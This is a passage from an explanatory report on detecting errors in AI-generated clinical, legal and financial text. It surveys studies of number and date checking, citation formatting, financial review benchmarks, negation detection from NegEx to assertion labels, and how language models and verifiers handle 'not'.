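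Someone who asks on day 40 would conclude from this error that the deadline had passed and give up a right they still had. Someone who asks within the first 30 days would only appeal earlier than necessary. Taranukhin and Shwartz wrote this example by hand, along with the 18 sample answers in their pilot study, so it shows how a correct number can be wrong for a particular reader but doesn't measure how often AI tools make the mistake.

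Their test for which statements need support is close to the definition of a high-consequence span. They call a statement "consequential" if the user would plausibly act differently depending on whether it is true, including in how they treat a deadline or a right. They would also give no credit for handling uncertainty to an answer that presents an unsupported deadline as settled law. This approach can catch errors that comparing digits can't, but it needs someone who knows the law and the facts of the user's case.

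### Citations that change when a model reformats them

A chatbot can also introduce errors into a citation after a lawyer has checked it. *Bye-bye, Bluebook?* (Dahl and Martínez, 2026) describes a filing from April 2025 in which a lawyer at Latham & Watkins, a leading US firm, asked a chatbot to format a reference to a source she had already found. She supplied the correct title, year and link, but the chatbot returned a citation with a different title and the wrong authors. She filed it as part of an expert's sworn declaration.

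Dahl and Martínez tested six recent models by giving them accurate details of 914 legal sources and asking for citations in the style of the *Bluebook*, the standard US legal citation manual. On average, 42.6% of the citations followed the rules completely, ranging from 22.7% for DeepSeek V4 Flash to 51.3% for Claude Opus 5.

Most of the failures would not mislead a judge. The scoring required an exact match, including italics and small capitals, and in many wrong citations a reader could still identify the source. Serious errors were rare, but some were only a few words long:

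- One model turned "Campbell v. Ins. Serv. Agency" into "Robert v. Campbell".
- For an unpublished case, a model invented a volume and page number in a series of printed law reports.
- A model shortened "rev'd on other grounds" to "rev'd". The full phrase tells the reader that a higher court overturned the decision for an unrelated reason, so the point may still stand. The short version suggests that the case is no longer worth citing.

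A check limited to numbers would catch the second error and miss the other two.

Letting GPT-5.6 Sol reason before answering raised its score only from 42.2% to 47.5%, and giving it the relevant rules without reasoning raised it to 63.1%. It worked better to have the model sort the details into labelled fields, such as volume, page and year, and have an ordinary program write out the citation. This raised the average over the six models from 42.6% to 75.0%. The program made no mistakes on the benchmark when the fields were right, so the remaining errors came from the models' reading of the request. Someone checking the citations therefore only has to compare a few fields with the source.

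### Models as reviewers of financial documents

Financial reports often give the same figure in two places, so a reviewer can sometimes find an error without any other source. *Are Large Language Models Reliable Reviewers?* (He, Gu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a report that puts growth in passenger numbers at 10.9% in its text and 5.7% in its table. As with "fifteen (30)", the conflict reveals an error but not which figure is right.

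He et al. used GPT-4o to plant errors in 973 financial documents, mostly in Chinese, and five experts checked the results. The 4,123 errors fall into three groups. General errors include impossible dates such as 30 February. Knowledge errors include confusing a price-to-earnings ratio with a price-to-book ratio. Reasoning errors include miscalculations and figures or dates that contradict each other. The errors also include wrong units. A reviewer had to return the faulty sentence and name the type of error.

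| Group | Reviewer | Errors found | Flags that were correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| General | GPT-4o | 78.8% | 39.2% |
| | Qwen3-14B | 49.8% | 53.2% |
| | People | 60.6% | 83.3% |
| Knowledge | GPT-4o | 52.4% | 43.2% |
| | Qwen3-14B | 33.3% | 53.6% |
| | People | 44.7% | 85.0% |
| Reasoning | GPT-4o | 57.4% | 28.4% |
| | Qwen3-14B | 22.6% | 40.7% |
| | People | 44.0% | 84.6% |

GPT-4o found more errors than people did in every group, but it also raised more false alarms. On reasoning errors, it raised about five false alarms for every two errors it found, while people raised roughly one for every five or six errors they found. Which is the better reviewer depends on how much trouble a false alarm causes, as in the rule for when a check is worthwhile. Having the model flag sentences and a person dismiss the false alarms would combine their strengths, though the study didn't test that.

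GPT-4o wrote the errors in the test and helped filter them, which may have made them easier for it to find. But the test counted a flag as false if it marked the right sentence with the wrong error type, so some of the false alarms would still have led a reader to the right sentence.

In tests reported by He and colleagues, F1, a combined score for finding errors and avoiding false alarms, fell from 40% to 17% as documents grew from about 2,500 words to 50,000. A contradiction between the first page and an appendix is hard to see unless the reviewer compares the two directly. Reasoning raised Qwen3-14B's overall score from 27% to 43%. GPT-4o dates from 2024, so these results are a poor guide to what the best models can now find.

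In 2024, researchers reported that about 5% of the numbers in AI-written summaries of financial reports were hallucinations. At that rate, a summary with 40 numbers would contain about two that the report didn't support. Models have changed so much since then that the finding is mainly of historical interest.

Human-written reports also contain errors. In 50 real financial documents, He and colleagues counted 187 errors, an average of almost four per document. A summary that is faithful to its source could repeat them.

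### Who can check and who pays

The fields differ in what a checker can compare the text with and in who suffers if an error gets through.

| Field | Where the source is | Where models did worst | Who bears the loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinical notes | Recording or transcript | Drugs and allergies; invented details | The patient |
| Contracts | The signed contract | Numeric clauses and obligations, mainly their scope | The client |
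| Court filings | Published cases and rules, outside the filing | Citation format; occasionally a name or a case's later history | The client, and the lawyer if the court imposes sanctions |
| Financial documents | Other passages and tables; the company's accounts | Finding contradictions and miscalculations | Investors and lenders |

The third column doesn't support ranking the fields by risk, because the financial benchmark tested models as reviewers and the others tested them as writers. But it suggests that a check for contracts should cover the whole clause around an amount, and that a check for financial reports should compare figures across the document.

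Of these documents, only court filings regularly expose the person who signs them to a penalty for errors. Elsewhere, the person deciding how much to check may lose little if the check fails. The contract in *Perini v. Greate Bay Hotel & Casino*, which Roy Choudhury and colleagues cite, shows how far a loss can exceed the fee for the work. People drafted it without a clause excluding liability for indirect losses such as lost profits, and the builder had to pay $14.5 million, more than twenty times its fee. A checker who weighs the cost of a check against the fee rather than the client's possible loss will check too little.

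## Checking numbers and dates

The hard part of checking a figure in AI-written text is deciding which number in the source it should match. A program can then compare the two without error. The table follows a dose through the procedure. The note reads "give 0.5 mg twice daily", and in the transcript the doctor said "500 micrograms, morning and night".

| Step | Note | Transcript |
|---|---|---|
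| Find the values | "0.5 mg", "twice daily" | "500 micrograms", "morning and night" |
| Tie each to what it measures | Size of a dose; doses per day | Size of a dose; doses per day |
| Convert to a common form | 0.5 mg; 2 | 0.5 mg; 2 |
| Pair the values | Dose with dose, frequency with frequency | |
| Compare | Both pairs are equal, so the line passes | |

### From digits to a comparison

The simplest way to find values is to search for a pattern, such as digits followed by a unit. This is fast but misses values written in words, such as "half a milligram". Entity recognition, in which a small trained model labels dates, sums of money and other quantities, catches more. Developers also have to decide what to ignore. *Beyond fabrication* (Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues, 2026) presents a checker for research papers that skips whole numbers, because most of them are counts, indices and years.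 In a patient's notes, the same rule would miss doses such as "5 mg".

Errors can also enter the source text before the checker reads it. Software often has to convert a scan or PDF into text first, and *How Far Is Document Parsing from Solved?* (2026) shows such software changing a timeout of 30,000 milliseconds to 300,000, a rate of 26% to 20%, and a score of 92 to the 90 printed beside it. A checker that relied on the converted text would reject a correct summary.

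Next, the checker must establish what each number measures. *NumTrace* (Zhu, White and colleagues, 2026), a test of AI agents that read company filings, uses five properties for this: entity, concept, period, unit and scope. For "$4.2 billion", the checker needs to know which company the figure describes, whether it is revenue or profit, which year it covers, whether the source counts in dollars or thousands of dollars, and whether the figure includes subsidiaries.

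Converting values to a common form prevents false alarms. *Neuro-Symbolic Verification of LLM Outputs for Data-Sensitive Domains* (Sigloch and Benzmüller, 2026) gives the example of "2024-11-03" in the source and "03.11.2024" in the report, which is the same date in German notation. An American might read the second as 11 March, so the program needs a rule for which convention applies. Sometimes the unit isn't printed near the number. Large US investment managers list their shareholdings on Form 13F, which gave values in thousands of dollars until 3 January 2023 and in dollars from then on. A program that didn't account for this change would get some values wrong by a factor of a thousand.

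The checker then has to pair each value with the right one in the source. *Document-Level Tabular Numerical Cross-Checking* (2025) points out that a company's disclosure document can contain thousands of numbers, and 3,000 numbers make about 4.5 million possible pairs. Searching for the same digits can only find agreement, so the checker has to search by meaning to find a contradiction. *SEVA* (2026), a trained verifier, pairs "500 participants" with "500 volunteers" and "12 countries" with "8 different nations", and reports that the second pair doesn't match.

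The last step allows for rounding. Alfaqeeh and colleagues accept a number with d decimal places if

|source value − stated value| ≤ ½ × 10^(−d)

If a paper states 0.8749 and the results file contains 0.87487, the number passes because the difference is 0.00003 and the limit is 0.00005. For percentages, the program also tries multiplying the source value by 100, so 8.04% matches 0.0804. This rule suits measurements, but account numbers need an exact match. If a threshold applies, such as the debt limit in a loan contract, the checker has to compare both the original and the rounded value with it.

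### The right number from the wrong row

Zhu and colleagues asked agents how many shares the investment group Point72 held in the games company Take-Two Interactive at the end of 2022. GPT-6 Astra answered 256. That number appears in the filings, so a check that searched them for the digits would pass the answer.

| Property | The answer | The row containing "256" |
|---|---|---|
| Shares in | Take-Two Interactive | Take-Two Interactive |
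| Date | End of 2022 | End of 2022 |
| Unit | Shares | Shares |
| Number | 256 | 256 |
| **Holder** | **The whole Point72 group** | **One firm in the group** |

The group held 2,854,645 shares. Everything matches except the holder, and the error makes a holding of almost three million shares look trivial.

The benchmark has 540 questions about US company filings. An automatic scorer checked separately whether the digits in each of the agent's claims matched the cited source and whether the claim correctly identified what the number referred to.

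| Agent | Digits match | Refers to the right thing | Right digits, wrong thing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 99.0% | 93.8% | 6.2% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 98.8% | 94.7% | 5.3% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 95.2% | 84.6% | 14.9% |

These agents rarely miscopied a digit. Between 68% and 82% of their faulty claims had the right digits attached to the wrong thing, or correct arithmetic on the wrong inputs. Questions about a group's combined holdings were the hardest. About 91% of the claims in those answers had matching digits, but fewer than half referred to the right thing. Those questions covered only nine groups. The agents could read only a limited number of passages per question, so some errors may reflect missing evidence.

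When the researchers examined the claims the scorer had marked as failed, they found 18 kinds of fault in the scorer itself. Fixing them raised Claude's score for referring to the right thing from 70.8% to 93.8%, although Claude's answers hadn't changed.

Alfaqeeh and colleagues found the same pattern in research papers written by AI agents. They labelled 256 numbers from 18 submissions by hand. About four in five of the unsupported numbers existed in the agent's files but belonged to a different experiment, measure or run. A check for whether the number appeared anywhere accepted 87% to 95% of these misattributed numbers.

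Their own checker compares the words around the number in the paper with the labels around it in the results file:

score = shared words / (√(words in either place) × √(words around the claim))

If nine words surround the claim, five label the result and three appear in both, there are eleven different words in total and the score is 3 / (√11 × √9), or about 0.30. The checker certifies a number only if its score is at least 0.12 and is higher than the scores of ten decoys, which are slightly altered values in the same sentence. In one paper, "0.1000" matched 24 places in the agent's files. The best match was a configuration setting that scored 0.11, so the checker didn't certify the number. People who examined the claim agreed that it came from the wrong source.

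The checker certified 85 numbers, of which 78 were traceable to the right result. But it certified only about a quarter of all the claims, and most of the others were also traceable, so treating every uncertified number as an error would produce mostly false alarms. Claude Opus 5.5, working from the same evidence, accepted more of the traceable numbers but also about three times as many misattributed ones. A sensible approach would be to let the checker certify what it can and send the rest to a model or a person.

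### FactCC, HERMAN and their successors

*Evaluating the Factual Consistency of Abstractive Text Summarization* (Kryściński, McCann and colleagues, 2019) describes FactCC, a model that judges whether a news article supports a sentence in its summary. Labelled examples were expensive, so the researchers made their own by altering sentences from the articles. One rule swapped numbers, turning a $12.6 million debt into $3.45 million. Another inserted or removed negations, turning "Snow was predicted" into "Snow wasn't predicted". On 503 sentences from real summaries, FactCC was right 74% of the time, giving the supported and unsupported groups equal weight. The same kind of model trained on general entailment examples scored 52%, barely better than guessing.

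*Reducing Quantity Hallucinations in Abstractive Summarization* (Zhao, Cohen and Webber, 2020) introduced HERMAN, which checked only quantities, including dates, times and sums of money. A summarising system produced several candidate summaries of an article, and HERMAN chose the one whose quantities the article supported best. The paper includes an early example of a number taken from the wrong place. An article about a volcano in Indonesia mentioned that a 2014 eruption had killed more than a dozen people, and a summary reported at least 11 deaths in the new eruption.

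To train HERMAN, the researchers labelled every quantity in a human-written summary as verified, but many of those summaries contained figures that weren't in the article. More than half of the summaries in the collection included a quantity, while fewer than 16% of those in the test set shared one with the article. Some of the gap comes from paraphrase, but HERMAN must also have learned to accept some unsupported numbers.

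Later detectors read longer sources than HERMAN, which read only the first 400 tokens of an article, and they mark individual faulty words. *LettuceDetect* (2025) labels each token of an answer as supported or unsupported. On RAGTruth, a collection of real model answers, its larger version scored an F1 of 79% for deciding whether an answer contained an error, against 63% for GPT-4 Turbo. General-purpose models also came to do much of the checking, since they can judge a claim from written instructions without special training.

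### Rules, similarity scores and trained detectors

Some developers avoid using a language model as the checker, so that the checker can't repeat the mistakes of the model that wrote the text. Zeba, Al Mamun and colleagues (2025) built a rule-based checker for summaries of hospital records, described in *Mitigating Hallucinations in Healthcare LLMs with Granular Fact-Checking and Domain-Specific Adaptation*. The checker splits the summary and the record into single statements and compares them. It has separate tests for numbers, the order and timing of events, negation, similarity of wording, and whether one statement implies another.

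In a test on 3,786 statements from 104 summaries, 89% of the checker's positive verdicts were right (its precision), and it picked out 82% of the relevant statements (its recall). The rules give the same verdict every time, and a hospital can inspect them. However, the overall scores don't show how well the number and date rules work on their own.

Sigloch and Benzmüller combine rules with a neural network in a system that drafts damage reports on medical devices. Exact rules compare dates, identifiers and numeric values. The system checks ordinary sentences by converting each one into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and measuring how close it is to the source. Similarity scores are a poor test for a dose or a date because two sentences that differ by one digit usually have very similar embeddings.

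The system detected over 83% of hallucinations in the structured items and 72% of invented content in free text. It also cut report-writing time by 30%. Since an exact comparison of two dates doesn't fail, most of the hallucinations it missed in structured items were probably missed earlier, when the software was finding or pairing the values. To make the model less likely to invent missing facts, the system lets it draft a description of the damage only if the input identifies the device by type, serial number and category, or gives the category, a description of the damage and the party involved.

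Kovács, He and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Document Grounding*, trained detectors on material that earlier ones handled badly, including program code and the output of programming tools. As in FactCC, they planted errors in correct text, but a language model chose the edits. Software then applied each edit, so the exact position of each error was known. This produced 74,285 new examples, about half with errors. Their best detector is a small model with two billion parameters that reads up to 32,768 tokens at once.

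The detector's overall span-F1 was 0.689. This measure counts characters, so the detector gets partial credit for marking half of a wrong date and loses credit for marking the correct words beside it. About 68% of the characters it marked were part of an error, and it marked about 70% of all the characters that were part of an error.

| Material | Span-F1 |
|---|---|
| Descriptions of software projects | 0.866 |
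| Wikipedia articles | 0.817 |
| Research papers | 0.749 |
| Questions and answers in 14 languages | 0.732 |
| Output of programming tools | 0.719 |
| Program code | 0.602 |
| RAGTruth | 0.574 |

The detector scores lowest on RAGTruth, where human annotators marked errors that models had made on their own. Planted errors may be easier to find, partly because the detector trained on so many of them. The annotators may also have been less consistent about where an error begins and ends.

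On code, two much larger general-purpose models scored at most 0.22 with instructions alone. They often flagged correct new lines as unsupported because those lines weren't in the source. Tool output is closer to a clinical note or a contract extract, because a typical error is one wrong count, version number or file name in an otherwise fluent answer. The scores cover all kinds of error, so a hospital or law firm would still have to test the detector on its own doses or deadlines.

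### Claims about quantity that contain no number

A check that starts by finding digits will miss claims that contain none, such as "revenue increased". Li and Liu (2026), in *When Financial Fine-tuning Fails*, sort invented financial claims into three levels by how a program could detect them. They tested Mistral-7B, an older, small model, on 240 inputs and compared it with two versions given extra training, one on financial writing and the other on financial writing, finance questions and calculations.

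| Level | Example | Method of detection | Original model | Financial writing | Writing, questions and calculations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Amount with a currency | "USD 1.3 billion" | Search for a currency and a number | 5.4% | 82.5% | 90.8% |
| 2. Amount without a currency | "3.3 billion" | Extract the number and look for it in the source | 3.3% | 34.6% | 45.8% |
| 3. Implied quantity | "revenue increased" | Compare meanings | 17.9% | 3.8% | 13.3% |

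Each percentage is the share of summaries that the detector flagged at that level. Level 3 also includes unsupported growth rates, so some claims there contain numerals.

The models learned in training what a financial summary usually contains, and they included those details even when the source lacked them. One input said that a company's data-centre revenue had risen 142%. A trained version reported growth of 13% and revenue of USD 1.3 billion, though the input contained no sums of money. The phrase "USD 1011 million" appeared in half of the outputs of the version that had also practised calculations. An organisation that processes many documents could look for such repeats, because the same figure shouldn't keep appearing in summaries of unrelated companies. These rates come from a small model after a particular kind of training, so they are weak evidence about current leading models.

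The 17.9% in the last row is mostly false alarms. The original model had correctly repeated phrases such as "remained stable" from the source, and the detector flagged them because they matched its patterns. The level 1 search made similar mistakes on real company filings, where it flagged 35% of the original model's summaries even though the amounts were in the source.

Properly checking the claim that "revenue increased" can take more work than checking a number. The program has to find revenue for two comparable periods and subtract the earlier figure from the later one. If the source gives only one year's figure and no information about the trend, it doesn't support the claim.

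### Letting software supply the value

Copying errors can't occur if the model never writes the digits. In *Towards Verifiable Text Generation with Symbolic References*, Torroba Hennigen, Shen and colleagues (2023) had models write the name of a data field wherever a value belonged, and ordinary software filled in the value. For the invented patient, the model would write "give `dose` `frequency` until `end_date`", and the software would take all three values from the prescription record. If the model names a field that doesn't exist, the text reads "undefined", which is much easier to notice than a plausible wrong dose.

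The model can still choose the wrong field. The researchers tested this on summaries of basketball games, which are full of similar numbers. Over 99.5% of the references were correct in context for both GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. When a program instead searched finished summaries for values that matched the data, only 35% to 46% of its links were correct, because many fields contained the same number.

Each reference also serves as a link that lets a reader point at a number and see where it came from. In a study with 60 participants, each person judged four game summaries, two with these links and two without. The flawed summaries had one reference to the wrong field, whose value was within two of the correct one. With the links, participants took 20% less time on average and felt 5% more confident in their answers, but they were no better at finding the errors. A reader can use a link to confirm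 that a number matches a field, but still has to notice if it is the wrong field, such as rebounds instead of assists.

Software can do calculations in the same way. The model writes "first quarter plus second quarter", and a program works out the half-time score. On arithmetic problems with large numbers, this raised GPT-4's accuracy from 64% to 75%, though accuracy was slightly higher, at 79.5%, when the model wrote a complete program. The model still writes the words around each value, so a summary can give both scores correctly and name the wrong winner.

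Newer systems divide the work in the same way. In one, models sorted the details for legal citations and a program wrote the citations, more accurately than the models did. In the tests by Zhu and colleagues, the models quoted the lines they relied on and chose the formulas, while software did the arithmetic. Both the high rate of matching digits and the kind of error that remained are to be expected from this design.

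For documents without data fields, the model can quote the source exactly, and a program can then search the source for the quotation and reject it if one character differs. A client who reads the contract's exact words also sees any "unless" that a paraphrase might have dropped. But a genuine quotation can come from the wrong place. *Same-Number Citation Swaps* (2026) examined 192 financial calculations in which a model had cited its sources. In 37 of them the cited source didn't support the calculation, and 27 of those 37 still gave the right final number. A second model then estimated the probability that each source was the right one. A cut-off of 0.8 would have held back all 27, but the highest score among them was 0.79, just below the cut-off.

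### An audit of a medical verifier

Most tests of checkers use planted errors or a sample of verdicts. *Mitigating Hallucinations in Medical Question Answering on ESC Cardiology Guidelines* is unusual because people reviewed every claim the verifier rejected in the first round. GPT-5.4 answered 160 questions about heart disease from memory. A smaller model, GPT-4.1-mini, split each answer into single claims and checked them against passages from European guidelines. GPT-5.4 then rewrote the rejected claims, in up to three rounds. The researchers ran this three times with each of four ways of searching the guidelines, which produced 1,920 final answers.

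| What the reviewers found | Rejected claims | Share |
|---|---|---|
| The claim contradicted the guideline | 284 | 47% |
| The claim agreed with the guideline, and the verifier was wrong | 235 | 39% |
| The claim was correct according to another source | 50 | 8% |
| The claim followed a different version of the guideline | 37 | 6% |

Fewer than half of the rejections were real hallucinations. A study that trusted this verifier would report about twice as many as there were.

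False alarms introduced errors as well as wasting time, because the system acted on them. After grouping repeated claims, the researchers counted 59 distinct hallucinations, of which the rewriting fixed 38. They also counted 75 correct claims that the verifier had wrongly rejected, and the rewriting turned 15 of those into errors. The final answers contained 49 errors that the verifier still rejected, and the rewriting had introduced 17 of them (35%). Showing the rejections to a person before changing the text would probably have prevented some of these errors.

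One of those 49 errors appeared in 1.7% of the final answers, but that figure leaves out errors in claims the verifier accepted. A doctor reviewed 100 accepted claims without seeing any model's verdict and found five wrong. Adjusting for how the researchers chose the sample gives an estimated error rate of 3.2% (95% confidence interval 0.7% to 6.7%), or about 450 errors among all 14,274 accepted claims. That is roughly one error for every four answers, so the true share of answers with an error is probably well above 1.7%.

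All five errors the doctor found were small departures from the guideline. Two answers defined a type of rapid heart rhythm as at least 175 beats per minute instead of the guideline's 170. One gave a blood pressure target that left out 130, which the guideline includes. Another raised a recommendation from class IIa to the stronger class I, and the last widened the group of patients for whom exercise counts as low-risk.

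The researchers suggest adding a checker that compares the numbers and the strength of each recommendation with the guideline, and estimate that it would have caught four of the five. They haven't built it. It would have to compare numbers exactly, since a tolerance of 3% would accept 175 in place of 170. It would also have to treat the ends of a range as separate values and record whether each end is included.

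Some evidence supports two cheaper measures: running the check several times and having a second model recheck accepted claims. A single run caught only 36% to 41% of the 59 known hallucinations, while three runs together caught 71% to 80%, for a few cents more per question. More runs would presumably also raise more false alarms, so they are better suited to a system that refers claims to a person than to one that rewrites them automatically. For the second measure, the researchers had GPT-5.4 recheck 300 accepted claims, and it disputed 11. The doctor found that three of those 11 were wrong, compared with two of 89 claims on which the models agreed. These numbers are small, but they suggest that a doctor with time to read only a few claims should start with those on which two verifiers disagree.

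## Checking negations

A program can compare "0.5 mg" with "500 micrograms" by converting both to the same unit, but no such conversion exists for negation. Removing "no" from "The patient has no history of stroke or heart disease" leaves the other nine words unchanged, so a measure of shared words would rate the true and false versions as nearly identical. "Denies chest pain" and "no pain in the chest" mean almost the same thing but share only two words.

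### Cue and scope

To check a negation, a person or program has to find its cue, the word that negates, and its scope, the stretch of text the cue applies to. In these invented sentences, the cues are bold and the scopes are italic:

- The patient **denies** *chest pain* but has had palpitations, with **no** *fever or cough*.
- The supplier is **not** *liable for lost profits* **unless** *the loss results from fraud*.

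In the clinical sentence, the scope of "denies" ends at "but". A program that extended it further would record that the patient had no palpitations. In the contract, "not" protects the supplier, but "unless" excludes fraud from that protection. The table shows what a client would conclude from three versions of the clause.

| Version | Loss from fraud | Any other loss |
|---|---|---|
| The contract | Supplier may have to pay | Supplier doesn't pay |
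| Summary without "not" | Supplier doesn't pay | Supplier may have to pay |
| Summary without the "unless" clause | Supplier doesn't pay | Supplier doesn't pay |

The last version is right about most losses, so the error is easy to miss. Models dropped conditions like this one when extracting clauses from real contracts.

The cue can also be a prefix, as in "afebrile" (without fever), a verb, as in "failed to attend", or a phrase after the finding, as in "pneumonia ruled out". Sometimes even people can't tell which words a cue negates. In *Fine-Tuning Large Language Models for Structured Extraction of Infectious Disease–Related Information*, which used notes from Japanese primary care, many of the model's errors came from lists such as "Diarrhea, nausea negative", which could mean that the patient has neither symptom or has diarrhoea without nausea. A checker should refer such a line to whoever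 wrote it.

### From NegEx to assertion status

Hospitals needed to detect negations long before language models could write medical records, because a search for "pneumonia" also returns records that say the patient doesn't have it. NegEx, a program from the early 2000s, handled this with lists of phrases. *Negation detection in Swedish clinical text* explains that the program takes a sentence and a medical finding and looks for three kinds of phrase. Some negate what follows ("no signs of"), some negate what comes before ("unlikely"), and some only look like negations. For instance, "no increase in swelling" doesn't mean that there is no swelling.

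A successor called ConText also identifies when a finding occurred and whether it belongs to the patient or someone else. According to *ContextD*, a Dutch version of the method, the scope runs from the cue to the end of the sentence unless a word from a set list ends it sooner. With "but" on that list, ConText would handle the palpitations correctly.

Such programs miss any wording that nobody listed. *Locally deployed large language model for real‐world lecanemab eligibility pre‐screening* compared a rule-based program with a language model at judging whether 99 patients were eligible for an Alzheimer's drug. The program was right for 79.8% of patients, about 14 percentage points below the model, and some of its 20 errors came from unusual ways of stating that a scan showed no bleeding. But a language model isn't always the better choice. In *Optimized BERT-based NLP outperforms zero-shot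 methods for automated symptom detection*, a small model trained on German clinical text handled negation better than two general-purpose models not trained for the task.

Absence is one of several ways a note can qualify a finding, which researchers collectively call assertion status. *ClinicalBench* (Stinard, 2026) uses seven labels: present, absent, possible, conditional, hypothetical, historical, and family history. One example sentence in the paper needs several of them.

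| Words in the note | Status |
|---|---|
| "denies chest pain" | Chest pain: absent |
| "sister had MI at 45" | Heart attack: family history |
| "will consider statin" | Statin: hypothetical |
| "if lipids remain elevated" | High blood fats: present, by implication |

A checker can use these labels to reduce both the source and the note to pairs such as "penicillin allergy: absent" and compare them, even when the two texts use different wording. The same comparison would catch a drug that the doctor only considered but the note records as given.

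### Labels on 43 patients' records

Stinard's system attaches a status and a time to every fact in a patient's records before a model searches them. A second step, called routing, selects the facts that suit the question, so that a question about current drugs doesn't bring up old ones. The test has 400 questions about 43 patients from one US hospital.

On 50 of the questions, two physicians other than Stinard compared the system's answers with those of the same model working alone. Both physicians accepted 24% of the model's answers and 46% of the system's, a gain of 22 points (95% confidence interval 5.1 to 31.5). But the model alone had no access to the patients' records, so the gain may come largely from that access. The physicians also disagreed, and one, a resident with no earlier connection to Stinard, accepted 64% of the model's answers and 66% of the system's.

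An automatic score on all 400 questions allows fairer comparisons. The model was Claude Opus 4.6.

| What the model received | Correct |
|---|---|
| No records | 21.8% |
| Passages found by an ordinary search | 50.8% |
| Passages and linked facts, without labels | 50.0% |
| Passages and linked facts, with labels | 46.2% |
| The same, with routing | 60.2% |
| All the patient's notes, without labels | 59.2% |

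The labels alone raised accuracy on negation questions by 22.7 points but made answers about the order of events less accurate. Adding routing more than made up for that loss, but the full system scored only one point higher than a model that read all the notes. The system reached 68.5% when Stinard told it the type of each question, so better routing could increase its lead.

The automatic score looks for keywords, ignores negation in several types of question, and agreed with a physician's verdict only 54% of the time. Physicians also found that 56% of the reference answers they reviewed were defective. One cause was that the labeling program treated "history of CHF" as heart failure that had gone away, whereas doctors usually mean a chronic condition. A checker that relied on those labels would make the same mistake in every such note.

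Across six models, the gain shrank as the score without records rose. Claude Opus 4.6 gained 43 points from a base of 23%, and the much smaller Qwen3.5 35B gained 21 points from a base of 40%. All six models finished between 56% and 66%, so those that started higher had less room to gain. The pattern doesn't mean that better models need labels less, since Opus had one of the lowest starting scores. Stinard, who founded a company exploring uses of the technology, also thinks the pattern is probably statistical.

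### How models process "not"

A model can register a negation and still give the wrong answer. Suppose a model rates "bird" 20 times as likely as "dog" after "An animal that can fly is a", but only twice as likely after "An animal that cannot fly is a" (invented figures). The model is sensitive to the negation, because the odds moved toward "dog", but it isn't accurate, because it would still write "bird". This is how the six models that Zhou and colleagues tested could nearly always register a negation and still get about half of the negated prompts wrong. Studies up to about 2023 often concluded that models were insensitive to negation, but the final answer alone can't show whether a model missed the negation or registered it and still answered wrongly.

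To find where the handling of negation failed, the researchers stopped the later layers of each model from bringing in information from earlier words. Accuracy on negated prompts rose from 50.5% to 67.8% for Llama 3.1 8B and from 45.2% to 65.9% for Mistral 7B. The middle layers had often computed the meaning of the negated phrase, for example by turning "not gas" into something close to "solid" or "liquid", but the later layers then overrode that result. All six models date from 2023 to 2025.

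The October 2026 tests by Yoon and colleagues included more recent models and covered facts, logic puzzles and images. After a negation was added, the eight models repeated a previously correct answer in 37% to 71% of cases. The two commercial models, GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Sonnet 5, are not their makers' strongest. They did worst on one of the logic sets, where they repeated the earlier answer about two-thirds of the time.

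The open models repeated their original answer more often when they had been more confident of it. The researchers traced this to a mechanism that weakens the original answer without reliably excluding it. In Gemma 3 12B, one component's attention to the words that point to the answer, such as "Spain", fell from 36% to 9% when the model succeeded, but only from 38% to 17% when it failed. Training the model to make a larger correction when it was more confident raised the share of changed answers from 47% to 85% on five sets of questions it hadn't trained on, with little loss of general ability. Developers therefore seem able to reduce this weakness.

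### Whether verifiers catch a flipped negation

A verifier has an easier job than the models in those tests, since it has both texts in front of it and only has to decide whether they agree. Doan, Hiraoka and colleagues (2026), in *Polarity Composition Hypothesis*, describe that decision as a multiplication:

result = match × polarity of source × polarity of claim

The result is the match score multiplied by the polarities of the source sentence and the claim. Match is 1 if the two sentences describe the same event and 0 if they don't. Polarity is +1 for a plain sentence and −1 for a negated one. A result of +1 means the claim is true, −1 means it is false, and 0 means the source doesn't show which. If the transcript has "The patient is allergic to penicillin" and the note has "The patient is not allergic to penicillin", the result is 1 × 1 × (−1) = −1. If both sentences are negated, the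 result is 1 × (−1) × (−1) = +1, so the claim is true.

On simple invented sentences such as "John did not visit PlaceA", the small open model Qwen3-8B was almost always right. The researchers then tested models on 155 pairs of natural sentences, each in four versions, with neither sentence negated, both negated, only the first negated, or only the second negated. Qwen3-8B judged 80.2% of the versions correctly but got all four right for only 54.8% of the pairs. Phi-4 Mini, a smaller model, judged 54.8% of the versions correctly and got all four right for 18.1% of the pairs. Judging one wording of a claim correctly is therefore weak evidence that a verifier understands the negation in it.

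The formula also fails on "No one visited PlaceA", which contradicts "John visited PlaceA". The subjects differ, so match is 0 and the result is "unknown". Medical notes have the same problem when "no known drug allergies" is compared with "allergic to penicillin". The researchers didn't measure how often models get such sentences wrong.

Seo, Moon and Lim (2025), in *The Impact of Negated Text on Hallucination with Large Language Models*, tested a task closer to a verifier's. They added one "not" to each of 1,200 answers, dialogue replies and summaries, which made true texts false and false texts true, and asked small open models whether each contained a hallucination. Mistral 7B correctly flagged 578 of the about 600 false texts but accepted only 39 of the about 600 true ones, so it was flagging nearly everything with a "not" in it. The other three models showed the same tendency, and neither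 worked examples nor step-by-step reasoning reliably helped. Such a verifier would be useless for a patient's notes, where "no fever" and "denies chest pain" are routine.

Specialised scoring tools can also mistake harmless negations for errors. *Do Automatic Factuality Metrics Measure Factuality?* (2024) used negations to reword summaries without changing their meaning. Scores from two tools, MiniCheck and UniEval, changed markedly, while those from a ChatGPT-based judge changed less. In *Stress Testing Factual Consistency Metrics for Long-Document Summarization* (2025), MiniCheck's scores barely changed, but another tool, AlignScore, gave sharply lower scores on legal text.

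There appears to be no published study that reverses single negations in clinical notes or contract summaries and counts how many a current leading model catches. FactCC's developers inserted and removed negations in 2019, but in news sentences. Ghafouri (2026), in *Can LLM Judges Catch Unsafe Clinical Actions?*, planted eight kinds of error in records of AI agents working with patient data, including wrong doses, units and codes, but none was a reversed negation. The study does show how much a judge depends on its evidence. Six open models wrongly flagged more than half of the correct cases when they saw only the agent's final answer, but only 7% when they could also see the agent's actions and the data it had received.

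In *Towards Better Aligned LLM Judges for Radiology Report Evaluation* (2026), AI judges found most of the false findings that researchers had inserted into radiology reports but undercounted missing findings. Dropping the "no" from "no fracture" creates a false finding, while adding a "no" hides a real fracture. If this pattern carries over to negations, judges will be better at catching a dropped "no" than an added one. In an allergy record, an added "no" is the more dangerous error.

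### Positive and opposite questions

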